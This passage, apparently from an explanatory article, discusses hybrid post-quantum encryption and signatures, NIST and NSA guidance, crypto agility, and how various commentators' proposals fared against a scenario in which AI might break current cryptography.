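If the old and new methods fail independently, a hybrid of the two is ten times safer than the new method alone. But the failures may be related, because an AI good enough to break the new method's lattices might well have broken the old method's elliptic curves first. If the new method fails only when the old one has failed too, the hybrid's risk is 5 percent, the same as the new method's alone, and the old method adds no protection.

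Coker notes that hybrid encryption, which combines a post-quantum method with an elliptic-curve one, needs more computing, but that most of the extra data comes from the post-quantum method. A common version of ML-KEM has a 1,184-byte public key, and the elliptic curve adds 32 bytes. Hurst recommends using hybrid encryption now for any traffic that must stay confidential for years.

In November 2024, Bernstein (2024), in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, asked NIST to retire elliptic curves much faster where they are used alone, but still welcomed hybrids that combine them with post-quantum algorithms. NIST's final report accommodates hybrids, and Ivezic reports that products using hybrid key exchange can pass federal validation. The NSA's approved list includes ML-KEM on its own, not as part of a hybrid.

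Hybrid signatures need more care, because the software checking a message must require both signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker method, and the hybrid is less secure than the stronger method alone.

### What the warners had wanted

Justin Drake, who had wanted large holders to move their coins at once, got the least from the December measures. The government told operators of classified systems to remove methods that cryptocurrencies also use, but that instruction wasn't addressed to Bitcoin's owners. Ma quotes Matthew Prince suggesting that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards, which is close to Drake's phrase "post-AI cryptography", but nobody can yet promise that the standards will hold up against AI.

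Haseeb Qureshi's recovery plan for blockchains relied on hash-based signatures as an emergency backup. The NSA already approves such signatures for software, so they were a conservative choice. He still has to persuade the people who run blockchains to use them.

In July, Matthew Green hoped that AI would test the new systems before the world came to depend on them. Heeding the call to hurry leaves less time for that testing, and the reported pause in AI cryptography research reduces how much of it gets done. Speed is still probably the better choice for encryption, where a hybrid lets people adopt ML-KEM without relying on it alone.

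Govind Pimpale, who had the largest worry, also proposed the largest change, a network of go-betweens that could work without public-key encryption. None of the December measures attempts this. They do address his smaller worry, that AI would break the replacement algorithms before people had finished installing them. The NSA asked for systems with enough memory and processing power to accept another change of algorithm. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the aim as replacing algorithms while preserving security and keeping operations running. A bank that could do this in weeks could survive having several algorithms broken in a row, as long as cryptographers still had a sound one to offer.
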